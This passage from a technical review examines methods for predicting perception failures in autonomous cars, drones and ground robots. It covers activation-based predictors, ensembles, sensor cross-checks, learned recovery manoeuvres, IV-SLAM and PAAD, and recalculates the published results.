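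Rahman's simple statistics had the highest AUROC in three of the four combinations of detector and dataset. On BDD, Yatbaz and colleagues' method, which zeroes weak activations, missed fewer bad frames. It missed 11% and 17% with the two detectors, compared with 20% and 35% for the simple statistics. Yatbaz and colleagues report missed errors without false-alarm rates, so some of this gain may come from a threshold that raises more alarms.

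### Newer tests on camera and lidar detectors

Mean average precision is an awkward label for safety purposes, because averaging over object types can hide a single missed pedestrian. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) instead labels a frame as an error if the detector misses any object in it. Its predictor uses four backbone layers and learns a weight for each. It had the highest AUROC with both detectors tested, scoring 0.84 on KITTI and 0.72 on BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, and 0.91 and 0.80 with the newer DETR. The second layer received the most weight on KITTI and the third on BDD100K, so the best layer to use depends on the data.

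With the new labels, zeroing the weak activations lowered the AUROC in three of four cases, whereas in the 2024 study it had raised the AUROC in all four. Whether zeroing helps therefore seems to depend on what counts as an error.

The highest AUROC also didn't guarantee the fewest missed failures. With DETR on KITTI, Keser and Knoll's predictor missed 21% of the bad frames at its chosen threshold, while two simpler methods that read only the last layer missed 6%. Some of the predictor's false alarms were arguably correct. In one, the detector had found distant vehicles that the human annotators had left unlabelled.

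Keser and Knoll's comparison with the detector's own confidence is hard to interpret. They say one rival method uses only confidence scores, but elsewhere they describe the work they cite for it as using backbone activations. The rival method did better than both last-layer methods on BDD100K and worse on KITTI.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested confidence more clearly, on a lidar detector called CenterPoint. The data came from nuScenes, a collection of 20-second drives annotated twice a second. A frame counted as an error if CenterPoint missed a road user within 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side, which happened in about 15% of the test frames. The predictor, also called TRIM, computes five statistics for each channel in two backbone layers, 1,920 numbers in all, and uses the four most recent frames together.

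TRIM had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same predictor given a single frame. The AUROC for CenterPoint's confidence, measured by its highest detection score, was 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which makes a high top score more likely. A car that CenterPoint detects with high confidence can therefore make a frame look safe even when CenterPoint has missed the cyclist beside it. The highest score is a crude summary of confidence, so a better summary might still predict errors.

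An AUROC of 0.704 is still weak. To catch 80% of the bad frames, TRIM raised an alarm on 50% of the good ones. Those rates imply that about 22% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 15% for random warnings. To catch 95%, it flagged 76% of the good frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as supporting evidence, not as an alarm to rely on alone.

They also moved the label forward in time to test whether activations give advance notice of errors. A version reading three layers had an AUROC of 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for the frame half a second later and 0.687 for the one a second and a half later. An object that CenterPoint misses now is likely to be missing from its output half a second later too, so persistent errors may account for some of the result, as Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge. To show real lead time, they would have to score only the moments when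 a new error begins.

Reading activations takes little extra computation because the detector has already produced them. TRIM's final network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and summarising the activations takes less than a millisecond on a high-end graphics card. Yatbaz et al. (2024), in *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, found that activations from earlier layers revealed a lidar detector's errors better but required more computation.

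Predicting failure from a network's activations requires access to them, which a company buying a closed detector may not have, and the method can't be used on a program without a network. If an object leaves almost no lidar returns, the activations also contain little trace of it. A label for the whole frame doesn't identify which object the detector missed. With such labels, a predictor can also score well by recognising busy streets, where a miss somewhere is more likely, and this may explain some of these predictors' success.

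An older method uses activations for novelty detection, which is a separate subject. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that stores which neurons were on and off for every training example the network got right, then checks at run time whether the current pattern is close to a stored one.

### The spread of several networks' outputs

An ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. The networks usually agree where the training data determine the answer and tend to disagree elsewhere, so the amount of disagreement serves as the warning.

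For a network that estimates distance, Rabiee and Biswas treat each of the N estimates μᵢ as the centre of a bell curve with variance σ², and combine them:

mean = (1/N) Σ μᵢ

variance = σ² + (1/N) Σ μᵢ² − mean²

Suppose three networks locate a post at 10.0, 10.4 and 12.6 m. The mean is 11.0 m, and the disagreement contributes a variance of about 1.31 m². If σ is 0.5 m, the total variance is about 1.56 m² and the standard deviation is 1.25 m. The chance that the estimate is off by more than 1 m is about 42%. If all three networks had estimated 11.0 m, the standard deviation would be 0.5 m and the chance would be about 5%.

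The value of σ matters because it sets the risk when the networks agree. The networks don't supply σ, so Rabiee and Biswas tuned it on training data with known depths. An ensemble therefore needs some labels too, though only to set a single number.

Dropout randomly switches off units in a network, so repeated passes through one network give a spread of outputs similar to that from several networks. iVOA used it to identify when its own failure predictor was uncertain. Dropout avoids training several networks, but the running time still grows in proportion to the number of passes.

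Neither method can reveal a mistake that all the versions share. Three networks trained on the same images may all miss a glass door and output the same distance to the wall behind it. If the networks are object detectors and none of them detects a pedestrian, there are no boxes for that pedestrian to compare. Both methods also require the perception program to be a neural network, so they cannot be used with ORB-SLAM or iVOA's geometric stereo program.

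### Contradictions between sensors, frames and programs

The comparison that produced iVOA's training labels can also run while a robot drives, if the robot keeps the second sensor. If the two estimates contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. A simple version of this check requires no training.

Hu compares a detector's output with a list of reference objects, which can come from another sensor, another vehicle or a shared model of the surroundings. For each reference object j, the program looks for the detection i that matches it best, where a match is the overlap of the two boxes multiplied by the similarity of their labels. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. With J reference objects, the score for missed objects is

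(1/J) Σⱼ [1 − maxᵢ(overlapᵢⱼ × similarityᵢⱼ)].

Suppose the reference objects are a truck and a pedestrian. The detector's box overlaps the truck's by 0.8, but it is labelled a car. In Hu's table, cars and trucks have a similarity of 0.9, so the match is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the truck counts as 0.28 missed. The detector has no box for the pedestrian, which counts as 1. The frame's score is the average, (0.28 + 1)/2 = 0.64. The missed pedestrian adds far more to it than the mislabelled truck.

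Hu adds checks for the faults that a camera-based predictor overlooks. If the data in the network barely change between frames, the input may have frozen. If the data don't vary across the image, they may be missing. If processing takes too long, something is delaying the program. These checks need only a few sums per frame.

Hu's method treats its references as the truth, so a wrong reference produces a false alarm or hides a real error. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal et al., 2018) avoids outside references by using images the car already has, from earlier and later frames and from both cameras of a stereo pair. If the detector finds another car in one image and loses it in the next, one result is probably wrong. Hu points out that this may not catch an object that the detector misses in several consecutive frames, or a fault that affects both cameras at once. For example, a pedestrian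 whom the detector never finds produces no contradiction between images.

Identifying which source is wrong is harder than noticing that two disagree. If a camera reports free space and a lidar reports an obstacle, either could be wrong. If a radar agrees with the lidar, the camera is probably wrong, provided that only one sensor has failed. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2023) covers both detecting a fault and identifying where it is. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), several different perception programs each produce a list of objects, and a voter drops any list that deviates too far from the others before the car combines the rest. The permitted deviation is based on a hazard analysis.

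A vote works only if the programs fail independently. Programs trained on similar data can make the same mistake and outvote the one that is right, so Aslam and colleagues also include a lidar program that uses no learning. It groups nearby points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. Comparing the outputs takes little computation, but running several perception programs at once takes much more. Extra sensors also cost money, and Yatbaz and colleagues note that fitting them purely to monitor other sensors does not always make economic sense in a production car.

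### One stereo network, three ways of predicting its errors

Most of these studies use different detectors, labels and data, so their scores can't be compared. Rabiee and Biswas directly compared three methods on GA-Net, a neural network that estimates depth from a stereo pair. The methods were a separate predictor that reads the image, an ensemble of three GA-Nets, and dropout with three passes. Each predicted, for every pixel, whether the depth would be off by more than 1 m.

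The tests took place in AirSim, a realistic driving simulator. The networks and the predictor were trained in a simulated city. One test used new routes through that city, and the other used a residential neighbourhood that was not in the training data for GA-Net or the predictor.

In the city, the separate predictor had a published precision of 0.633 and a recall of 0.870, compared with 0.664 and 0.853 for the ensemble. In the new neighbourhood, the separate predictor had a precision of 0.616 and a recall of 0.816, compared with 0.673 and 0.827 for the ensemble. Each method therefore appears to catch more than four in five failures, and about two in three of its warnings appear to be correct.

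That reading is probably wrong. Rabiee and Biswas also tested dropout without tuning σ, and report that it predicted almost no failures. Its recall should then be close to zero, but the published figure is 0.5000. That would make sense if the figure averages the recall for failed pixels (close to 0%) and for good pixels (close to 100%). The published precision of 0.9875 would likewise average 100% for its few warnings and 97.5% for the pixels it classified as good. If so, about 2.5% of the pixels were failures.

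With that share fixed, one can calculate the figures that matter for a robot, which the table gives per 10,000 pixels. The last two columns are calculated from the published table; Rabiee and Biswas do not report them.

| Test and method | Published precision | Published recall | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City (about 250 failures): separate predictor | 0.633 | 0.870 | 199 | 530 |
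| City: ensemble of three | 0.664 | 0.853 | 186 | 370 |
| City: dropout, three passes | 0.590 | 0.800 | 168 | 730 |
| New neighbourhood (about 474 failures): separate predictor | 0.616 | 0.816 | 353 | 1,080 |
| New neighbourhood: ensemble of three | 0.673 | 0.827 | 340 | 600 |
| New neighbourhood: dropout, three passes | 0.631 | 0.812 | 340 | 880 |

In the city, the separate predictor caught roughly 80% of the failures, and about 27% of its warnings were correct. The ensemble caught roughly 74%, and about 33% of its warnings were correct. These reconstructed values can be checked against the F1 scores Rabiee and Biswas published, which combine precision and recall in one number. The calculation doesn't use those scores, and its results reproduce all six to within 0.0002.

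In the city, the separate predictor caught 13 more failures per 10,000 pixels than the ensemble but raised about 160 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed failure is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm. In the new neighbourhood, it again caught 13 more failures but raised about 480 more false alarms, which increases that ratio to about 37. The ensemble's advantage therefore grew in unfamiliar surroundings. These results cover only one threshold per method, and a different threshold for the separate predictor might narrow the gap.

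Rabiee and Biswas put more weight on another measure, the negative log likelihood, which tests how well the predicted probabilities match what happened. Lower is better, and the separate predictor scored best in both places, with −0.872 against the ensemble's −0.818 in the city and −0.806 against −0.770 in the neighbourhood. The measure matters when a planner or another program uses the probabilities themselves and not just an alarm. The predictor's lead is not surprising, because they trained it specifically to estimate the distribution of errors.

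Tuning σ was essential. The untuned ensemble caught only about 15% of the city's failures, by the same calculation, and untuned dropout caught almost none. An engineer who adds dropout to a network and uses the spread without tuning it could therefore miss almost every failure.

The separate predictor took 16.7 milliseconds and 17 megabytes of graphics memory, against about 245 milliseconds and 222 megabytes for either alternative. Rabiee and Biswas describe this as more than 15 times faster, but that excludes the one GA-Net pass the robot needs anyway to get a depth map. If one pass takes a third of the ensemble's time, about 82 milliseconds, then GA-Net with the separate predictor would take about 98. The robot would get around ten depth maps a second instead of four, which is still a large difference for a moving vehicle.

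The researchers also trained three copies of the separate predictor and averaged their predictions in the new neighbourhood. By the same arithmetic, for every 10,000 pixels, the averaged predictions caught about 377 failures, more than any other method, but raised about 1,260 false alarms.

### When a separate predictor is the better choice

A separate predictor has its clearest advantage when the perception program, such as ORB-SLAM, can't estimate its own uncertainty well. Geometric programs like this can calculate a lower limit on their error, the Cramér-Rao bound, but the calculation assumes that they have matched the features correctly. That assumption fails on a moving shadow, so the calculated uncertainty stays small when the error is large. A predictor that has learned what such shadows look like doesn't depend on the assumption.

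Missed objects are the other strong case. A detector gives confidence scores only for the objects it detects, but the objects it misses are the ones a robot most needs to know about. TRIM's result against CenterPoint's confidence is consistent with this, although TRIM wrongly flags half of the good frames and so can't control a car's brakes by itself.

An ensemble is the stronger option for unfamiliar places when the perception program is a neural network and the vehicle has computing power to spare. It also needs fewer labels, because only σ has to be fitted, whereas a separate predictor has to learn to recognize failure from examples. But on a small drone or a cheap ground robot, running the perception network three times may not be feasible. The forest drone's predictor was similarly compared with the variance of the drone's own depth estimates.

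Gaussian processes gave the Oxford group the most suitable confidence on unseen road signs, and they may provide good uncertainty estimates without a second model. But their training computation grows with the cube of the number of examples, so doubling the data makes training take eight times as long. Approximations reduce the computation by using part of the data or simplifying the images, and Rabiee and Biswas argue that this limits their use on complex perception problems.

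Live comparison with another sensor is well suited to catching failures that all the learned methods share. For example, a frozen camera feed or a pedestrian whom every network overlooks is easier to detect with a lidar than with another network. A learned failure predictor can also help when the camera and lidar disagree and it is unclear which is wrong. If it recognises glare in the camera image, that is evidence that the camera is at fault.

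## How well did the warnings work on drones?

Most of the scores so far come from recorded images, and a predictor that sorts those images well may still help a moving robot very little. Daftry and colleagues tested their predictor in flight by comparing how far the forest drone flew between interventions with and without warnings.

### A network that reads images and motion

The predictor has two halves, each with the layout of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. One half receives single frames, and the other receives optical flow, a record of how far each part of the image has moved between frames, stacked over several frames. A shared layer merges their outputs into a list of features, and a support vector machine (a simple classical model) turns these into a failure score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less reliable images.

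The drone needs the motion half because it estimates depth from camera movement. When the camera moves sideways, a nearby trunk shifts against the background, and the size of the shift gives its distance. If the camera only turns, near and far objects shift together, so the frames contain no information about distance. Optical flow shows such a turn even when each individual frame looks good.

The researchers collected 60,000 images at several sites, in summer and winter, and labelled them using the drone's stereo camera. They used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, without dividing any continuous stretch of video between the two sets. Because 60,000 images are few for a network of this size, they first trained the image half on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the motion half on about 20,000 short videos of human actions. The stereo camera also depends on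 visible light, so strong glare could spoil both its depth map and the label based on it.

Depth error on the test images was lower after discarding the frames with the highest failure scores than after discarding frames by variance, the depth estimator's built-in measure of uncertainty. The researchers repeated the test with two other depth estimators, a neural network and a regression method. For the regression method, which had the largest errors, variance did little better than discarding frames at random. The researchers still expected that combining the failure score with the variance would work better than using either alone.

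### Over 1,000 metres between interventions

A score above 0.5 made the drone abandon its planned path. It moved sideways, up or down for three seconds without turning, until the images improved, and then resumed normal planning. The manoeuvre had to prevent a crash and produce better images. Moving without turning restores the shifts between images that depth estimation needs, and a new position may take the sun out of the camera's view. The researchers designed these movements by hand for the causes of failure they already knew about.

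At 1.5 metres per second, the drone with the predictor averaged more than 1,000 metres between interventions. It flew further than both the same drone without the predictor and one using an older controller that steered directly from the images. The difference was larger in dense forest.

The size of the gain is harder to establish, because the researchers published the comparison as a bar chart without printed values. Daftry's master's thesis, *Towards Scalable Visual Navigation of Micro Aerial Vehicles* (2016), reports an average distance of 580 m for an earlier version of the system without a failure predictor. If those flights are comparable, the predictor and its manoeuvres together increased the distance by a factor of about 1.7.

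The text also appears to swap the two forest densities. It gives one tree per 6 × 6 m for the low density and one per 12 × 12 m for the high density, although the first is four times as dense. Daftry's thesis repeats these figures. The researchers say the gain was larger in "high-density" forest because an overconfident decision is more dangerous there, which makes sense only if that forest had more trees. The numbers are therefore probably reversed, and the conclusion about dense forest probably stands.

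### Was it the warning or the manoeuvre?

Daftry and colleagues had no ground truth during the flight tests, so nobody can tell how many warnings were false alarms or how many interventions came without a warning. The paper also reports no lead times.

The researchers examined some of the images that triggered warnings, including overexposed frames, fast turns and open ground. They describe the open ground as a scene new to the predictor. Overexposure and fast turns are known causes of bad depth maps. The open-ground warnings are harder to judge because a depth program may well produce a bad depth map there, but there are also few trees to hit. A warning could therefore be right about the depth map without preventing a collision. Daftry accepts some false alarms, which he calls "ghost failures", because missing a real failure is worse.

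The flights also don't show how much of the improvement came from the warnings and how much from the manoeuvres they triggered. Every warning interrupted the planned flight and gave the camera a new viewpoint, so a drone that sidestepped at random moments might also have flown further. The researchers would have had to trigger the same number of manoeuvres at random to find out. The closest comparison is the fourth bar of the chart in Daftry's thesis, labelled "Ours with Confidence", for which the depth estimator's variance presumably triggered the manoeuvres. If so, the gap between that bar and the predictor's would show what the learned warning added, but Daftry doesn't describe this condition or state its distance.

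All of these flights used a light tether. Daftry and colleagues say the tether was there only to comply with federal rules and did not limit free flight, but they report no untethered flights for comparison. They also don't say how many interventions the average is based on.

### Learning which manoeuvre to use

A sidestep helps with only some failures. If the sun is directly ahead, for example, turning away may work better. In *Learning Robust Failure Response for Autonomous Vision Based Flight*, Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert (2017) kept the failure predictor and trained a second model to choose the response. The drone could move half a metre left or right, or turn 45 degrees left or right, each over five seconds. Turning is less likely to cause a collision, but it takes the drone off course. Moving sideways keeps the drone on course and helps it estimate depth, but it risks hitting something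 beside it.

To collect examples, the researchers carried the drone through the forest by hand for 20 km. Whenever the predictor signalled a failure, the system recorded one manoeuvre and whether the images recovered. This gave only 825 failures, so they used several images from each, for a total of 7,539.

They trained one classifier on the manoeuvres that had worked and another on those that hadn't. For an image x and a manoeuvre y, the first gives p₊(y|x), the probability that a successful manoeuvre from this image was y, and the second gives p₋(y|x), the same for an unsuccessful one. The drone picks the manoeuvre with the highest ratio

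p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x).

Suppose turning left accounts for 40% of the successes and 20% of the failures on images like the current one, while moving left accounts for 30% of both. The ratio of successes to failures is 2 for turning left and 1 for moving left, so the drone turns left. Using the ratio also corrects for how often the researchers tried each manoeuvre, because one they tried often will be common among both successes and failures.

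In more than 6 km of flight, the images recovered after 66% of the failures when the classifiers chose the manoeuvre and 43% when the choice was random. In over 3 km of tests with the drone carried by hand, the figures were 69% and 45%. Saxena's master's thesis, *Supervised Learning of Corrective Maneuvers for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight* (2017), includes the counts from the flights.

| Manoeuvre in flight | Recovered, random choice | Recovered, learned choice |
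|---|---|---|
| Move right | 20 of 43 | 31 of 45 |
| Move left | 18 of 42 | 29 of 43 |
| Turn right | 10 of 21 | 22 of 38 |
| Turn left | 15 of 38 | 28 of 40 |
| All | 63 of 144 (44%) | 110 of 166 (66%) |

The thesis lists 21 unsuccessful random right turns, but its percentage fits only if 21 is the total number of random right turns, so the table above uses 21 as the total. The two overall rates differ by about 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 33 if the trials were independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

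The measure of recovery is less reliable. During data collection, the failure predictor's own output determined whether the images had recovered, and neither document describes an independent check in the flight tests. If the predictor wrongly flagged a good image and its score then dropped, the manoeuvre would count as a success. A third series of trials, in which the drone only hovered for five seconds, would have shown how many flagged failures pass without a manoeuvre.

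The training data also raise doubt about the random baseline. In Saxena's table of manoeuvres from data collection, 378 of 588 (64%) led to a recovery, before there was a classifier to choose among them. (The table gives no reason for covering 588 manoeuvres and not 825.) This recovery rate is nearly as high as that of the learned choice in flight. Conditions may have been easier during data collection, or the rule for counting a recovery may have been more generous, since a brief improvement at any point in the manoeuvre was enough.

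### How many warnings for each crash avoided?

With the learned responses, the drone averaged over 1,200 m between interventions, more than twice as far as the version without a failure predictor. Saxena puts the improvement over the 2016 system at 10 to 20%. The forest's reported density was also much higher, at about two trees per 4 × 4 m, though Saxena and colleagues describe the forests in their comparison as "comparably dense".

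These figures allow a rough estimate of how many warnings it took to avoid one intervention, which is missing from the 2016 results. The table contains 310 warnings. If the 6 km of flight covers both halves of the table, the drone received a warning about every 19 m. If it covers only the flights with learned responses, the drone received one about every 36 m. Over 1,200 m, the drone would have needed about two interventions without the predictor and needed one with it, so it received roughly 30 to 60 warnings for each intervention avoided. Many of the warnings that did not prevent an intervention may still have been right about the depth map, but the drone spent up to five seconds on a manoeuvre for every 13 to 24 seconds of forward flight.

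The two documents also count interventions differently. In the conference paper, the drone tried another manoeuvre after a failed recovery, and three consecutive failures counted as an intervention. In the thesis, the drone landed where it was after a failed recovery, and the landing did not count. Under the thesis's rule, the 56 failed recoveries in the learned-choice flights would mean 56 landings in at most about 6 km, or one about every 107 m, which is far short of 1,200 m of uninterrupted flight.

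### Acting before the image fails

Saxena was concerned that waiting for a failure may leave it too late to respond, and that failures become too rare to learn from as the perception software improves. His thesis therefore also describes a version that can act on any image if a manoeuvre is likely to improve it. He defined image quality as 1 minus the failure score and recorded how it changed over more than 2,400 hand-carried manoeuvres. Four classifiers, one for each type of manoeuvre, then learned to predict whether that manoeuvre would make a given image better, worse or neither.

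About half of the training examples were in the "neither" class, so the first version rarely acted, and the drone averaged 948 m between interventions. Saxena then gave more weight to the examples with large changes in quality. The average rose to 1,318 m, compared with 1,232 m for the system that waited for a failure.

He reports this as a 7% improvement, but each average comes from roughly 4 km of flight, with about four interventions for the first version and three for each of the others. With three interventions in 4 km, the true average could plausibly be from about 460 m to 6.5 km, so there were too few interventions to rank the three systems. The recovery counts are more informative. On images that the older system would have flagged, the weighted version's manoeuvres worked 19 times out of 25 in flight, and the unweighted version's worked 7 times out of 23.

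Acting early also depends on how often the failure predictor updates its score. The drone's camera sent 15 frames a second, but the predictor produced only two scores a second, so at 1.5 metres per second the drone flew 75 cm between scores.

### Drones that lose track of their position

More recent work often concerns a different failure, in which the drone's estimate of its own position is wrong. Many drones track their position by visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with readings from accelerometers and gyroscopes. If the estimate drifts, the drone can hit a wall even when it has detected the wall correctly. Odometry programs usually report their uncertainty as a covariance, but *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a poor warning of failure. The researchers deliberately disrupted one program, RoVIO,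 with fast movements and blank surfaces. Along two of the three axes, its error went well outside the range implied by its covariance. One reason is that the program can attribute a mismatch between its sensors to a change in the accelerometers' built-in offset, which makes the readings look consistent while the position is wrong.

Their alternative uses only the program's velocity estimates from the last second and needs no learned model. When the sensor readings conflict, the estimated velocity becomes jittery. The method splits the velocity signal into frequencies and adds up the power above a cut-off, ideally set just above the highest frequency that the drone's real movement produces. High power above the cut-off is unlikely to come from the drone's movement, so it suggests that the estimate is failing.

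Lanegger and colleagues tested the method on 23 minutes of recordings from a real drone flying outdoors with three position trackers, based on a camera, a lidar and a radar. The method found 51 to 58% of the labelled failures, and 60 to 84% of its alarms were correct. These results measure detection, not prediction, because the labels mark moments when the position estimate was already wrong.

The precision would probably be lower in normal operation, where failures are much rarer than the roughly 8% of labelled time they made up here, so it is hard to compare with that of the warnings discussed earlier. The healthy recordings were also slow, averaging 0.14 metres per second. Faster flight raises the high-frequency power even when nothing is wrong, so a drone at the forest drone's speed might produce more false alarms. The researchers labelled most of the data by comparing trackers, counting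 one as faulty if it differed by more than 0.2 metres per second from two others that agreed. This method would miss a failure that two trackers shared, so they labelled segments by hand where several had clearly drifted.

In *Not Losing Your Way* (2026), a drone responds to poor tracking by adding visual features to its surroundings. The researchers flew a real drone through an indoor corridor covered in white cloth, which gave the camera nothing to follow. The average position error fell from 1.07 m to 0.56 m after the drone added features. The test does not yet show that flight became safer, because an external motion-capture system supplied the position for flight control and a bad estimate couldn't steer the drone into a wall.

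*Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) uses only simulated flights to test recovery manoeuvres after a drone's camera images stop altogether. The drone continues on its inertial sensors, and the simulator ends the run if it strays more than 2 m from its commanded position. A blackout is easy to notice because no images arrive, whereas an overexposed camera keeps sending them at the normal rate. A drone that can recover from a blackout would therefore still need a way to recognise glare.

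Other groups have flown drones with statistical bounds on the predictor's errors or with monitors based on language models, mainly to deal with unfamiliar failures. *DroneDiffusion* (2026) instead gives the warning to the path planner before the drone reaches the difficult area. A model that finds image regions from text descriptions marks overexposure, lens flare and transparent surfaces, and the planner uses the resulting map to generate a path. The researchers say they validated the transfer from simulation to reality. Their map covers hazards that affect cameras in general, whereas the forest predictor learned from the mistakes of one depth program and could in principle flag causes that nobody listed.

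## How well did the warnings work on ground robots?

The forest drones interrupted their flight when warned. Researchers working on ground robots have used failure predictions in other ways, such as giving less weight to misleading parts of an image, checking the next two metres of a planned path, and choosing a route through a building. Only the route planner controlled a real robot in tests. The other systems ran on recorded drives, where a warning can't change what the robot does next.

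### Giving misleading features less weight

*IV-SLAM* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2020) combines the visual SLAM program ORB-SLAM with a predictor of the matching error at each pixel. It uses the predictions to decide where ORB-SLAM looks for features and how much each feature counts, and has no alarm or threshold. IV-SLAM divides the image into equal cells and limits the number of features from each cell in inverse proportion to the cell's total predicted error.

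ORB-SLAM then searches for the camera positions and the map that together give the smallest matching errors. Let x be a feature's squared matching error, measured relative to the noise normally expected, and let c be the predictor's score at that pixel, from 0 (reliable) to 1 (unreliable). IV-SLAM sets

δ = 7.82 × (1 − c) / (1 + c)

and adds to the total error

x if x is below δ, and 2√(δx) − δ otherwise.

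(The published formula jumps at δ, so this is the standard continuous version, the Huber loss.) Above δ, the feature's pull on the solution drops to √(δ/x) of its full strength. If a feature's error is four times the expected noise, x is 16, and the pull is 70% of full strength when c is 0, 40% when c is 0.5 and 16% when c is 0.9. A suspect feature that fits the others closely keeps its full weight, which limits the harm from wrongly suspecting a good feature.

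Rabiee and Biswas chose ORB-SLAM because it already discards matches that disagree with most of the others, so any failures left are ones that careful engineering had not removed. Such checks work less well when most matches are bad, which is when the worst failures tend to happen. If the robot's own shadow fills much of the image, for example, the misleading features can outnumber the good ones and agree with each other.

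To test the system, the researchers recorded a little over 7 km of driving with a Jackal robot, indoors and outdoors, during one week on a university campus. They ran both programs on the test portion of this data and counted a failure whenever a program lost track of its position because it found too few matching features. They also used a simulated city and two public datasets, EuRoC (recorded on an indoor drone) and KITTI (recorded on a car).

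| Test data | Distance between failures, ORB-SLAM | Distance between failures, IV-SLAM | Translation error, ORB-SLAM | Translation error, IV-SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 357 m | 621 m | 9.20% | 5.85% |
| Simulated city | 313 m | 450 m | 18.20% | 12.25% |
| EuRoC | one failure | one failure | 5.64% | 4.74% |
| KITTI | no failures | no failures | 0.77% | 0.77% |

Translation error is the error in the estimated movement over a short stretch, as a percentage of the stretch's length. On the campus, where the stretches were 2 m long, it amounted to about 18 cm with ORB-SLAM and 12 cm with IV-SLAM. The comparison is slightly unfair to IV-SLAM, because the error covers only the parts of a drive where a program was still tracking the robot's position, and ORB-SLAM lost track in more of the hard parts.

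The increase from 357 m to 621 m is based on few failures. The test data were only part of the 7 km, and even over the full 7 km, ORB-SLAM would have failed about 20 times and IV-SLAM about 11 times. If the failures were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The comparison is somewhat stronger than that because both programs ran on the same recordings. The simulated city provides better evidence that IV-SLAM fails less often, because the researchers collected over 60 km of driving data there.

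The predictor also learned from data collected on the same campus, in the same conditions and week as the test drives. The results therefore apply to a robot working in a familiar place, and the gain could be smaller somewhere new.

On the public datasets, the predictions seem to help mainly when the images are difficult. KITTI has few difficult scenes, and ORB-SLAM never lost track of its position there, so IV-SLAM had little to improve. On EuRoC, about 70% of the total improvement came from a single recording, where the translation error fell from 14.86% to 7.85%. IV-SLAM was better on six of the eleven recordings, worse on four and equal on one.

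On two simulated routes with fast turns, IV-SLAM lost its position more often than ORB-SLAM. Rabiee and Biswas explain that IV-SLAM rejected unreliable features on the rough asphalt near the vehicle and couldn't find replacements because the view was changing too quickly. ORB-SLAM kept the bad features and continued tracking, but with large errors. It isn't obvious which is worse for a robot, because a program that has lost its position can report the loss so that the robot stops, whereas a robot with a badly wrong position may keep driving.

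### Checking the next two metres between rows of corn

The TerraSentia is a small four-wheeled robot that drives under the leaves between rows of crops, where low-hanging plants often cover its sensors. Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues trained a failure predictor for it called PAAD (*Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, 2022). PAAD takes a camera image, a lidar scan and the robot's planned path, and returns a probability of failure for each of the next ten points along the path. The last point is 1.8 metres ahead, about three seconds away at the robot's speed of 0.6 metres per second.

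The labels came from human takeovers. A failure was any state in which the robot couldn't continue along its row without help, so driving through a gap into the next row counted even if the robot hit nothing. The team used drives it had already recorded while testing the robot's navigation. It trained PAAD on five days of driving and tested it on two other days.

PAAD receives the planned path as a line drawn on a blank image from the camera's viewpoint. Earlier predictors, including the network that Kahn and colleagues used on pavements, take a list of steering commands instead. In the field, wheel slip and uneven ground made those commands noisy. When Ji and colleagues gave the older networks one image with several sets of commands, the networks predicted much the same outcome for all of them. The networks had learned to base their predictions almost entirely on the image, so they couldn't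 distinguish a robot driving down the middle of a clear row from one about to turn into the corn.

On the test days, PAAD's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.83, compared with about 0.10 for guessing and 0.70 for Kahn and colleagues' type of network. Using both sensors helped PAAD, which scored 0.78 with the camera alone and 0.67 with the lidar alone.

The team then tested PAAD on another 1.3 km of driving under a different navigation program that steered by camera. They call this a real-time test, but according to a footnote, they replayed recorded sensor data. PAAD produced ten scores a second and raised an alarm after three high scores in a row.

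| Predictor | Ordinary rows (750 m, 3 failures): caught | False alarms | Weedy rows (550 m, 8 failures): caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lidar rule | 2 | 10 | 2 | over 40 |
| Camera-only network | 3 | 20 | 8 | over 40 |
| Older network with camera and lidar | 3 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| PAAD | 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The lidar rule raised an alarm when objects within 30 cm blocked 85% of the forward view. In a corn field, such an object is often a leaf. PAAD caught 10 of 11 failures, and 10 of its 19 alarms were correct. That 53% precision depends on how often the robot failed, which was once every 118 m. If it failed once every 10 km and the false-alarm rate matched that of the ordinary rows, there would be about 13 false alarms for each failure.

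The results also don't include lead times, and the warnings may have come less than 1.8 m before the failure. PAAD's alarm score, which must exceed 0.5, is an average of the ten probabilities, weighted toward the near future. A perfect predictor would give 0 to every point before the failure and 1 to every point after it, so the average could exceed 0.5 only once the failure was at most 0.8 m ahead. The robot would travel another 12 cm while the system waited for three high scores, leaving a little over a second to react. That may be enough to stop a slow robot, but probably not to bring in a person.

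Ji and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are unavoidable when leaves cover both sensors. Schreiber, Ji and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* with ROAR, a predictor that keeps a summary of what the robot recently sensed and planned. ROAR learns to recognise when a sensor is covered and rely on the summary instead, so a leaf across both sensors needn't trigger an alarm if the row was clear a moment ago. In an example with artificially blacked-out sensors, ROAR's estimated risk started low and grew as the blackout continued, which is sensible because the robot keeps moving into ground it last saw some time ago.

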